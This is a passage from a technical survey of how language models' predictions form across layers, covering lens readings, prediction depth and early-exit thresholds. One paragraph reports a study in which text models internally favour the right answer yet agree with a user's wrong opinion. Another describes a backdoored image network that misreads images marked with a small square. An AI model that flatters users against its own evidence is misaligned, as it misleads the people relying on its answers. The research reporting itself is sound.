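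Large changes in the late layers also occurred when the model answered correctly. Li, Cheng and colleagues located the sharpest change between the distributions of neighbouring layers and found it at similar depths whether or not the model erred. They compared the average ratio before and after this change. The ratio moved towards the text in 85% of the errors. It moved towards the image in 89% of the correct answers when the text conflicted with the image, and in 91% of those when the text matched it.

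The contrast follows partly from the definition of an error, which is that the text's answer ranks above the image's at the last layer. Errors will therefore tend to show a shift towards the text, and correct answers a shift towards the image. The more informative finding is that the depth and size of a late change don't indicate whether it helps. The direction can't serve as a warning either, because no one knows which answer is right while the model is running.

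Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore based their correction on two quantities that don't require the right answer. One is the probability $c$ of the top token at the layer of sharpest change. The other is the share $\rho$ of that probability that survives to the last layer, with a maximum of 1. The final logits become a mixture:

$$\text{logits}' = (1-\lambda)\,\text{logits}_{\text{last}} + \lambda\,\text{logits}_{\text{change}}, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\rho)$$

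If the probability of "red" is .80 at the layer with the sharpest change and .20 at the last layer, $\rho$ is .25 and $\lambda$ is .60, so the earlier layer gets more weight than the last one. If the probability stays at .80, $\lambda$ is zero and the output doesn't change.

On the conflict questions, the correction raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 42.3% to 49.5%. Going back to a fixed layer at 75% of the depth, the median position of the sharpest change, raised it only to 45.9%, so the right layer evidently differs between questions. The gain was smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest of the five models, which went from 75.6% to 77.4%.

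The formula would restore a confident answer whether it was right or wrong. It works on these questions because the answer that late layers discard is often right. This also happens outside conflicts, since the formula raised LLaVA-1.6's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false reports, from 85.4 to 88.2 on a standard test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image.

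*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for the same pattern in text models, using 200 prompts per model in which a user states a wrong opinion. It measured the difference in lens readings between prompts where the model disagreed with the user and prompts where it gave in. The difference peaked at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B-IT and at 94% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, then shrank. In Llama-3.1-70B it kept growing to the last layer, with no sign of a late override. Even in the two smaller models, the peak doesn't show that the right answer was ahead in the runs where the model gave in. Testing that would require following the lens readings across the layers for those runs alone.

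### Wrong answers put right late

The opposite sequence also occurs. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that answer nearly all of the test questions correctly, and found that their middle layers often lean towards the wrong answer. The questions come in 278 pairs that differ only in an element such as a negation, so the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. For each prompt, Deng took the lens's logit for one answer minus its logit for the other, then subtracted the result for the second prompt of the pair from the result for the first:

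$$D_\ell = m_\ell(\text{first}) - m_\ell(\text{second}), \qquad m_\ell = \text{logit}_\ell(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}_\ell(\text{no})$$

Suppose the right answers are yes and then no. At the last layer the margins might be +4 and −3, so $D$ is 7. At a middle layer they might be +1 and +2, so $D$ is −1. Both middle-layer margins favour "yes", but the larger one is for the prompt where "yes" is wrong. Because $D$ is the difference between the margins, any constant preference for "yes" cancels out. Deng calls the largest excursion of $D$ to the wrong side, between 25% and 90% of the depth, the wrong-dip.

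Some of this dip comes from the logit lens. Deng also transplanted hidden states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and recorded which answer the model then favoured. These states pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but in Llama-3-8B the dip was 0.023, compared with 0.72 under the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-7B the dip was a clear 0.16, and it was 0.47 on a second set of 200 pairs, which ask who did what to whom.

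To see whether late layers correct these answers, Deng multiplied everything that the last 15% of layers add by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \alpha\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

At $\alpha=0$, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation-type pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but most of the errors were on pairs with a large dip. On the who-did-what pairs, its answer flipped for 29.3% of the third with the largest dips and 3.4% of the third with the smallest. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 0%.

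This test is less independent than it looks, because with $\alpha=0$ the last layers add nothing and the output is the logit lens reading at 85% of the depth. A pair that flips must have had a $D$ of the wrong sign at that layer, which lies inside the range where Deng looks for dips. The experiment does show directly what the model would lose by stopping at that depth.

Compression gives better evidence that the late layers do the correcting. Deng replaced the weights of the late MLPs in small Qwen2.5 models with simpler approximations, so these layers still ran but worked less well. Pairs with large dips were three to seven times as likely to flip as the others. When Deng compressed the middle MLPs in the same way, the flips had no reliable link with the dip. When Deng stored the weights with fewer bits, which disturbs all layers, the model's final margin predicted the flips much better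 than the dip did, so large-dip pairs are not simply the ones that the model only just gets right. However, pruning the middle MLPs of two larger models also flipped mostly large-dip pairs, which doesn't fit with the late layers doing the correcting.

How much a model relies on late correction depends on its training. Instruction tuning increased the transplant-based dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, but slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct answers alone raised the dip from 0.13 to 0.36, even though the model then answered every test question correctly. Adding a penalty for favoring wrong answers in the middle layers lowered the dip to 0.04 with the same accuracy.

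### Whether stopping early is a general remedy

For text classification with GPT-J, stopping after layer 16 raises accuracy by 10.3 points when the demonstrations have permuted labels and lowers it by 1.5 points when the labels are correct. It therefore improves average accuracy if more than about 13% of prompts have permuted labels. Removing the five heads instead lowers accuracy with correct labels by a similarly small amount and leaves the other late computation in place.

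Stopping a model early fails where the late layers complete the answer. On the arithmetic and invented-word puzzles of Jiao and colleagues, neither the right nor the wrong rule was readable before the late layers, so a model stopped earlier would have nothing useful to output. In the *Semantic Gravity Wells* runs where the model obeyed the instruction, the last few layers made the forbidden word less probable, so a model stopped before them would be more likely to use it. On Deng's pairs, a model stopped early would make errors that the full model corrects.

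A person running the model usually can't tell in advance whether a prompt contains false demonstrations, or whether the model's middle-layer answer is right. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* handles this by tuning a confidence threshold on examples with known answers. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers without the supplied context. This fallback can protect the model from false demonstrations only on tasks it can do without demonstrations. These are also the tasks on which its middle layers have a correct answer that later layers can replace with a wrong one.

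## Prediction depth of single examples and tokens

Prediction depth is the first layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. It gives a number for each input, whereas the critical layer describes two groups of prompts. Researchers have used prediction depth to measure difficulty, on the idea that harder inputs require more layers. This idea began with image classifiers, where it has good support. The support is weaker in language models because the depth varies with the lens and many of the tokens that settle early are very common.

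### Depth and difficulty in image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four sets of small images. They obtained a prediction from each layer using the labels of the training images most similar to the input at that layer. Average prediction depth was lowest for clothing, followed by house numbers, photographs in 10 classes, and photographs in 100 classes, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Among the individual images they show, those with a depth of zero look typical of their class, while those whose predictions settled only at the last layer are mislabeled or confusing. The same images had similar depths in networks trained from different random starting points.

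Deeper predictions also depended more on chance in training. For each dataset and architecture, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the images, so about 25 networks were not trained on a given image. Nearly all of these networks agreed on the image's class when its average prediction depth was low, but they often disagreed when it was high. Shallow predictions were also more often correct, though almost every network could give the same wrong answer at an early layer if an image looked like another class.

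Two further findings matter for language models. On average, images whose predictions settled in early layers also got their final answer early in training. They also had larger margins (the gap between the two highest logits). For one network type on the 10-class photographs, the correlation between prediction depth and the logarithm of the margin was −0.70.

To test the link with the margin, Baldock and colleagues trained the same type of network to tell horses from deer, using a loss that doesn't reward confidence and a very slow optimizer. The average margin fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated the images by class only in its last layers. The images were the same, so prediction depth can't depend on the image alone. This network was less accurate, at 69.5% compared with 87.6%, and Baldock and colleagues warn that other factors may have contributed.

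They also gave 40% of the training images random labels. The early layers grouped these images with their original class, and the later layers moved them to the false label the network had memorized. GPT-J shows a similar sequence when its prompt contains false demonstrations, but here the false labels were in the training data.

### Two depths for the same image

An image has one depth when the network trained on it and another when it didn't. Baldock and colleagues used the pair to separate four kinds of difficulty, here with their examples from the class "bird":

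| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Kind | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class | Birds against a blue sky, taken for airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare subgroups |

A single depth would class the airplane-like birds as easy, although the networks nearly always get them wrong. Low depth on a new image therefore means that the network reaches a clear answer, which may be wrong.

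For the 100 images closest to the ostrich corner (low depth in training, high depth when held out), reading the answer from layer 4 instead of the output raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. Much of this gain comes from how the images were selected. Low training depth means that an image's neighbours already carried its true label in the early layers, and high held-out depth means that the network's answer changed later. An answer that starts out right and then changes will usually end up wrong. This selection also can't be used on unlabelled images, because computing the training depth requires the label.

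### Pythia 12B and the order of learning

Belrose and colleagues tested whether depth and training time also go together in a language model. They chose Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, because its developers had published 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from its training. For each question, they found the checkpoint from which the model's answer no longer changed. They then computed the question's prediction depth in the finished model, once with each lens, and took the rank correlation between the two. The model saw no demonstrations. The text mentions twelve tasks, but the published results cover eleven, ordered here by how far the tuned lens leads:

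| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Tuned minus logit | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | −0.340 | 0.585 | 0.925 | 0.381 (F1) |
| QNLI | −0.099 | 0.409 | 0.508 | 53.0% |
| SST-2 | 0.292 | 0.555 | 0.263 | 64.7% |
| LogiQA | 0.277 | 0.498 | 0.221 | 21.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.077 | 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.485 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 32.4% |
| PiQA | 0.620 | 0.660 | 0.040 | 76.1% |
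| SciQ | 0.505 | 0.530 | 0.025 | 91.9% |
| WinoGrande | 0.537 | 0.517 | −0.020 | 63.9% |
| MNLI | 0.435 | 0.395 | −0.040 | 40.4% |
| RTE | 0.347 | 0.156 | −0.191 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, every correlation is positive, and the average is 0.49. When the model settles on its answer to a question late in training, its prediction for that question also tends to settle late in the network. The tuned lens gives a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight tasks, and the logit lens gives a higher one on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande.

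The training step is an odd measure of difficulty, though, because it records when the model's answer stopped changing, whether or not that answer is right. A question counts as easy if the model has given the same wrong answer since an early checkpoint. Wrong answers are common on some tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the model is right 53.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On LogiQA, which has four options per question, it does worse than guessing.

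The margin could also produce the correlation without any role for difficulty. If the final logit of "yes" is only 0.1 above that of "no", a small change from further training or another layer can flip the answer, which is unlikely if the difference is 5. Questions with small margins would then be late on both measures. This seems likely to be part of the explanation, since depth closely follows the margin in image classifiers, but Belrose and colleagues don't report correlations with the margin held constant.

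### What a negative correlation means

Noise in the logit lens would pull its correlations towards zero but not below it. It could therefore explain the near-zero value for QNLI, but not the −0.340 for QQP, which asks whether two questions have the same meaning. According to the logit lens, Pythia 12B's predictions tend to settle in earlier layers for the question pairs it learned later in training.

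A constant bias towards one label could reverse the sign. In this invented example, a 12-layer model answers four questions. Two of the answers are "no", which the model fixed early in training, and two are "yes", which it fixed late. The logit lens favours "yes" until the last few layers:

| Question | Final answer | Answer fixed at checkpoint | Depth, tuned lens | Depth, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
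| 1 | No | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | No | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | Yes | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 90 | 9 | 2 |

The rank correlation with the checkpoint is 1 for the tuned lens and −0.6 for the logit lens. Under the logit lens, a "no" settles late because it has to overcome the bias, while a "yes" ranks first almost from the start. But within each pair of questions with the same answer, both lenses place the later-learned question deeper. Computing the correlation separately for each final answer would therefore show whether a label bias caused the reversal.

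Belrose and colleagues don't report such a breakdown, but their results fit the explanation. The tuned lens leads by more than 0.25 on only three tasks: QQP, QNLI and SST-2. Each has the same two labels for every prompt, which is where a constant preference has the most effect. On the science questions of ARC and SciQ, where the options change from question to question, the two lenses differ by less than 0.08.

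The reversal means that whether hard examples settle late depends on the lens as well as the model. For QQP, they do with one lens but not with the other. The tuned lens deserves more trust because Belrose and colleagues showed separately that it is less biased. They also count its higher correlations in its favour, but this assumes that depth should rise with training time, so the same correlations can't be independent evidence that it does.

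### Right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty. If a model uses more layers when its uncertainty is higher, its wrong answers should settle at later layers than its right ones. The team gave five models released in 2023 and 2024 multiple-choice questions from 11 dataset families, kept only the questions that a model answered with a single letter, and decoded the layers with the tuned lens.

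In each model, the average probability of the chosen letter rises steeply at the same layers for right and wrong answers, but it stays lower afterward when the answer is wrong. The distributions of prediction depth also peak at similar layers for both groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models reach an answer at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty.

They also correlated depth with whether the answer was wrong. Because they tested some datasets in several versions, with and without a supporting passage for instance, there are 17 correlations for each model and 85 in all:

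| Model | Positive | At least 0.300 | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17 of 17 | 8 | 0.010 | 0.480 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17 of 17 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.363 | 0.23 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16 of 17 | 1 | −0.045 | 0.408 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 of 17 | 5 | −0.168 | 0.484 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 15 of 17 | 8 | −0.083 | 0.464 | 0.25 |

Of the 85 correlations, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.300. The paper's text gives 97% and 80%, which don't match the correlations it prints. By the correct counts, the link between depth and errors is slightly less consistent but stronger than the text suggests. Three of the four negative correlations come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

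The 85 correlations average 0.23. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a correlation of that size means the wrong answers settle about half a standard deviation later than the right ones. The steep rises at shared layers don't rule this out, because two groups of questions can have peaks at the same layers while more of the wrong answers fall in the later peak. The average trajectory would hardly show this difference. Uncertainty seems to shift prediction depth modestly, and by far too little for depth to show whether a particular answer is wrong.

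Wrong answers are also a rough proxy for uncertainty. A lucky guess counts as certain and a confident mistake as uncertain, and both errors probably weaken the correlation. They may also explain why, in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference in depth between wrong and right answers was larger on datasets where the model did better, after correcting for chance. Kim and colleagues take this pattern as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their use of layers to uncertainty, although the two larger models showed no significant trend.

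Lucky guesses alone could create such a trend. Suppose a model answers some four-option questions reliably and guesses at random on the rest, and every guess settles exactly four layers later than a reliable answer. If it answers 20% reliably, it gets another 20% right by luck, so half of its right answers are guesses, and right answers settle on average only two layers earlier than wrong ones. If it answers 80% reliably, guesses make up about 6% of its right answers and the difference is 3.8 layers, even though guesses still settle four layers later than reliable answers.

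### Common words and content words

Gupta and colleagues sorted next-token predictions on Wikipedia text by word class. They cut passages at random points, let the model predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which that token ranked top. They used 100,000 passages for each word class in each model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first ranked top near layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top near layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

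Gupta and colleagues read this as evidence that models use more depth for harder predictions. But determiners also appear early for another reason, which is that the tuned lens tends to show very common tokens, but not rare nouns, in the early layers whatever the prompt. Suppose it shows "the" at the first layer for 30% of all passages, regardless of content. Then 30% of the passages that do continue with "the" will get a first-appearance layer of 1, even if the model has not yet computed that prediction from the passage.

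Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they required the token to stay ranked first in every later layer. This requirement excludes cases where "the" ranked first early, lost that rank and later regained it. It doesn't exclude cases where "the" was a default guess that happened to be correct and stayed first. To tell whether an early "the" is a default or a prediction based on the input, one would have to compare how often "the" ranks first at layer 5 when the final token is "the" and when it is something else.

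Prediction depth depends on more than how common a token is. *Darkness Visible* gives three examples from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top prediction from layer 0. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11, the last. "Second" is a far more common word than "Lincoln", yet it reaches the top 11 layers later, probably because predicting it requires more of the prompt. The word "Abraham" alone makes "Lincoln" likely, and a tuned lens translator could even learn that link itself, without using anything the layers compute.

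### Facts that take several tokens

The answer to a factual question may span several tokens, as in "New York City". Gupta and colleagues traced such answers separately for each token, using only tokens that the model predicted correctly. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B:

| Token | First ranks top near layer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 of 32 | 1,397 |
| First of three | 27 of 32 | 409 |
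| Second of three | 20 of 32 | 846 |
| Third of three | 12 of 32 | 924 |

The fall from 27 to 12 is unsurprising. "City" is a likely continuation once "New York" is in the text, and later pieces of a split name often follow from the spelling alone. Judging by the prompt counts, the averages at different token positions don't cover the same set of answers, so the exact differences between positions are less reliable than their order.

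The reason the first of three tokens appears 12 layers later than a one-token answer is less clear. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model must predict the rest of the name before it can produce the first token. But tokenizers reserve single tokens for frequent strings, so three-token answers tend to be rarer names than one-token answers, and rarer names may just take more layers to recall.

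A follow-up by Gupta and colleagues on wrong answers gives some reason to doubt the planning explanation. They used another model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out the tested model's wrong answers and mark where each name ended. Later tokens of a name still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token. But the first token of a longer name no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer, although a wrong name requires as much planning as a right one. Gupta and colleagues suppose that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Another possibility is that a model falls back on familiar names when it doesn't know the answer, which would fit an effect of frequency.

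### Late tokens in long reasoning

In reasoning models, late settling goes with better answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured the share of late-settling tokens in solutions to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They compared the logit-lens distribution at each layer with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A token's settling depth is

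$$c = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) \le 0.5\}$$

and a token counts as "deep-thinking" if $c$ falls in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a model with 36. The definition in the paper also includes a running minimum, which is supposed to make it stricter. It has no effect, because the rule still returns the first layer below the threshold even if the divergence rises again afterwards.

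Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, the correlation between the share of deep-thinking tokens and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of 32 cases. Each correlation is computed from only five points, because Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and used each group's average accuracy. This averaging removes most of the variation between single solutions, so the share predicts whether a single solution is correct much less well than 0.687 implies.

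This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that wrong answers settle slightly later. But they measured the depth of a single answer letter, while the share of late-settling tokens describes a whole text and depends on the kinds of token in it. In the solution that Chen and colleagues plot, words like "and" and "is" settle early, and tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. Suppose that 5% of connecting words and 40% of mathematical symbols settle late. A solution with 80% connecting words then has a share of 12%, and one with 50% has a share of 22.5%, although no token settles any later. Solutions that calculate more and ramble less may simply be better. The longer solutions in these tests were less accurate on average, which is compatible with this explanation.

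In the plotted solution, prediction depth also changes with repetition. The prediction of the answer "13" settles in a late layer the first time and in gradually earlier layers as the model repeats it. The number's frequency in ordinary text is the same each time, but after the first time the model can copy it.

### Difficulty, frequency or the lens's reach

A better test of how difficulty affects depth varies the task and measures layer use by more than a lens's top word. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics. Its measures included how much skipping a layer changes later computation. The models effectively used about the same share of their layers on all three tasks, and models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers than the models they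 came from. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that later steps of an arithmetic problem don't use more depth than earlier ones.

These results are consistent with the large differences between tokens. A solution to a competition problem consists largely of ordinary connecting words, so its average prediction depth can match that of everyday text even if a few of its tokens need many more layers. But the results are evidence against the stronger claim that a model uses more layers on a problem because the problem as a whole is hard.

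Whether a model settles later on harder inputs may also depend on how it was trained. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task with adjustable difficulty. Models trained with fewer constraints reached plausible predictions earlier on easier versions of the task, but models that had to keep their general language ability did not. Transformers can therefore learn to settle later on hard inputs, rather than doing so simply because they have layers.

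In an existing language model, the depth of a single token depends on several factors. Word frequency and the surrounding text explain most of the difference between "the" and a noun, or between the first and third tokens of a name. They can't explain the correlations that Kim and colleagues found, because every answer there is a letter, so uncertainty probably has a small effect too. The choice of lens can have a larger effect, as the reversed sign on QQP shows. A researcher who wants to use depth to measure difficulty should at least compare prompts that end in the same token, which holds word frequency and any constant label bias fixed, and check that both lenses rank those prompts similarly.

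## Confidence thresholds for stopping early

Measuring prediction depth requires a full run of the model, so skipping the late layers to save time requires a rule that works partway through. The usual method is early exit, in which the system computes a prediction and a confidence score after each layer. If the score passes a threshold, the system outputs the prediction and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again. If no score passes, the system outputs the last layer's prediction.

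### Measures of confidence

The common confidence scores all come from the predicted probabilities. With $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest probability, they are

$$\text{top probability} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

A confident prediction has a high top probability, a large margin or a low entropy. These three scores always rank predictions in the same order when there are only two possible answers, but they can disagree over a whole vocabulary. For example, three tokens might have probabilities .60, .35 and .05 at one layer, while at another layer one token has .60 and forty others have .01 each. The top probability is the same at both layers, but the margin is .25 at the first and .59 at the second, so a margin rule stops more readily at the second. The entropy is 1.2 bits at the first layer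 and 3.1 bits at the second, so an entropy rule stops more readily at the first.

Some stopping rules use no probabilities. *DE$^3$-BERT* (2024) describes one, PABEE, that relies on agreement between the predictions of different layers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent predictors. In the invented 12-layer example, the logit lens gives the wrong answer at each of the first four layers.

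### From image classifiers to BERT

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the computation. They said a network overthinks when it can classify an image correctly before its last layer, which is a broader definition than Halawi and colleagues use. Overthinking is wasteful if the later layers keep the correct answer, and destructive if they replace it with a wrong one.

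One of their networks, VGG-16, classified 59% of the images in a 200-class dataset correctly. If every image had exited at the first classifier that labeled it correctly, average computation would have fallen by 43% and accuracy would have risen to 75%. No real system could do this, because it would need the correct labels, and the 75% is inflated because each image gets seven chances to be classified correctly. With a threshold on the top probability, the same network kept its accuracy using three quarters of the computation, but its accuracy fell to 44% when it used half. The best threshold, regardless of computation, gave 60.4%, which is less than 2 points above the original accuracy, compared with 16 points for exiting at the first correct classifier.

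In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and can classify it. They put a classifier after every layer and stopped when the entropy of a classifier's output fell below a threshold. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, this cut running time by 40% and lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.0%. A looser threshold cut running time by 47% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The time saved depends on the task. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, running time fell by only 11% when accuracy fell by the same 0.6 points.

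### Missing states in generated text

A classifier like BERT gives one answer, but a model that generates text predicts hundreds of tokens, and each prediction depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens. If the model stopped processing an earlier token after layer 3, that token has no hidden state for the attention heads in layer 6 to use.

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) fill the gap with CALM, a method that copies a token's last computed state to all the layers it skipped. To measure the harm from copying, they used an oracle, an idealized rule that uses the final answer to exit at the first-appearance layer. The oracle's tokens match the full model's choices, so any loss must come from the copied states. On news summaries, an 8-layer T5 model with this oracle used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which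 measures word overlap with a reference summary. The full model scored 38.32.

Each layer's attention multiplies the hidden state by that layer's own matrices to produce vectors called keys and values. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's keys and values to the skipped layers, the score fell to 23.02. When they instead copied the hidden state and let each skipped layer apply its own matrices, the score barely dropped. These multiplications take little compute compared with running the layers.

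### A threshold with a bound on the loss

CALM decides whether to exit at each token, but it chooses its threshold by comparing whole texts, because those are what users care about. A different word early in a summary may change what the rest says, or it may only replace one adjective with another. The user sets a tolerance $\delta$ for the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the early-exit text and the full model's text. The user also sets $\epsilon$, the accepted risk that the chosen threshold exceeds this tolerance. Schuster and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05.

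The procedure starts with a strict threshold and generates texts for $n$ calibration prompts. It then tests the hypothesis that the true average difference exceeds $\delta$. If the measured average is $\hat E$, a simple valid p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\ \delta - \hat E))^2}$$

If $p$ is at most $\epsilon$, the threshold passes and the procedure tests the next lower one. At the first failure, it stops and returns the last threshold that passed. If the strictest threshold fails, the model runs in full. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the total risk at $\epsilon$, regardless of the list's length.

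Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and there are 1,000 calibration prompts. A threshold with a measured difference of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.007 and passes. A threshold with a measured difference of 0.07 has a p-value of about 0.17 and fails, even though 0.07 is within the tolerance. The measured difference must be at most about 0.061 for a threshold to pass. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula, which lets thresholds pass with measured differences closer to the tolerance. The bound applies to the average over prompts, so the difference on a single text can be much larger. It holds only if later prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

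CALM can also bound the loss of quality relative to reference texts. This bound is often less strict, because an early-exit text can differ from the full model's text and be just as good. The threshold can also decline as the text gets longer, since an error near the start affects more of what follows. With a base threshold of 0.8 and the settings used for summaries, the threshold starts at 0.82 and falls to about 0.72.

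With the margin as the confidence score, Schuster and colleagues obtained these results for the 8-layer model. The speedups are estimates for generating the whole text:

| Task | Layers, oracle | Layers, δ = 0.1 | Speedup | Layers, δ = 0.25 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.5 | 5.73 | 1.41× | 2.62 | 2.57× |
| English to French | 1.3 | 3.35 | 2.01× | 1.76 | 2.83× |
| Questions about a passage | 1.2 | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.03 | 1.88× |

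On summaries, the stricter rule used almost four times as many layers as the oracle. Part of the difference comes from the caution built into the calibration, and part from the confidence score. A score based on the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers takes less compute, but it did worse and saved no layers on summaries at the stricter tolerance.

Computing the margin also adds computation, because the model has to score every token in the vocabulary after every layer. On summaries with the stricter tolerance, the total number of arithmetic operations more than doubled. Generation still became faster because the next layer can start while the processor is calculating the margin.

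*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) adjusts the threshold while the model is in use. For each token, the method records an early layer's confidence and whether that layer's prediction matched the full model's. It uses these records to estimate the probability of a match at each confidence level, then picks the lowest threshold at which that probability is high enough. The method can adapt to new kinds of prompt, but it doesn't give CALM's statistical guarantee.

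### Exits that change the model

All three systems learn to predict at their exits, and they differ in what the training changes:

| Method | Adjusted in training | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues, exits only | The added classifiers | The correct label |
| Kaya and colleagues, joint | The whole network | The correct label at every exit |
| Xin and colleagues | The model and its last classifier, then the other classifiers alone | The correct label |
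| Schuster and colleagues | The whole model | The reference text, at every layer |
| Logit lens | Nothing | None |
| Tuned lens | The translators | The model's own final distribution |

CALM reads every layer through one shared output matrix, much as the logit lens does. But CALM is trained to predict well from every layer through this matrix, while an ordinary model is trained to do so only from the last layer. An exit after 2 of 8 layers in CALM therefore shows that a model can learn to answer that early, but it isn't evidence that an unmodified model has its answer by that layer.

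Joint training can make a large difference. When Kaya and colleagues trained VGG-16 together with its exits, accuracy with half the computation rose from 44% to 56%, and the best accuracy rose from 60.4% to 63.4%. Xin and colleagues froze the model before training the earlier exits because joint training would generally have made the last layer's output worse. This makes their exits closer to a tuned lens, but the exits are trained to predict the correct label, so they can extract an answer from the hidden state that the model itself wouldn't give.

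### Confidence that comes too late or too soon

An exit rule relies on confidence because it can't know whether later layers would change the prediction. If the top token is already final but its probability is still low, the model runs extra layers that don't change the prediction. The rule can also stop too soon, when an early layer is confident in a token that later layers would replace.

In the image networks, when an internal classifier gave the right answer and a later layer lost it, the classifier's confidence averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Most of these images therefore continued past the layer that had classified them correctly. Early exit worked much better in a network that an attacker had tampered with. When an image had a small white square in the corner, the full network almost always labeled it a dog, and it classified only 12% of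 such images correctly. Early exit with a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%, because the early classifiers were not affected by the square and their confidence was high enough to trigger an exit.

Kaya and colleagues also tested a score that adds up the differences between the final prediction and all the internal ones. It identified errors better than the final confidence. Of VGG-16's wrong answers, 24% had higher confidence than the average correct answer, but only 5.5% had a lower score, meaning less disagreement. Like prediction depth, though, the score requires the final prediction, so it can be used to flag a doubtful answer but not to decide when to stop.

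In the protein models of *From Words to Amino Acids*, too, the top prediction often became final well before its probability did. A confidence threshold would keep such a model running after its choice of amino acid was fixed. In the larger ESM2 models, however, agreement with the final top prediction also rose most in the last layers. Agreement is also easier to reach with about 20 amino acids than with a text model's vocabulary.

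The protein study measured how well models rank mutations by their effect on a protein when every input stops at the same layer. It didn't test a confidence threshold. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the middle layers already did well and later layers added little. In the two largest ProGen2 models, performance hardly changed after about half the layers. For such a task, someone could use test data to choose one stopping layer for all inputs, without needing a confidence score.

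### Settling and skipping in SmolLM3 and OLMo3

Gu and colleagues measured both quantities on the same text, which shows how much depth a threshold loses. They used SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) and OLMo3-7B (32 layers). They tested the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and their own method, LexFrame, which reads a hidden state by running it through the model's remaining layers with some of the attention removed.

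In LexFrame[1], the state still attends to the earlier tokens at each remaining layer, but those tokens no longer attend to one another. A linear estimate of a typical attention output replaces their attention outputs. LexFrame[0] also uses this estimate for the state, so the state gets nothing more from the earlier tokens. LexFrame[2] restores one round of attention among the earlier tokens.

Over 8,128 positions, Gu and colleagues measured the settled share, the average share of layers from the prediction depth to the last layer. They then tested an exit rule that stops when the top probability passes a threshold. They set the threshold on half of the text so that the exits agreed with the full model 95% of the time, and counted the skipped layers on the other half:

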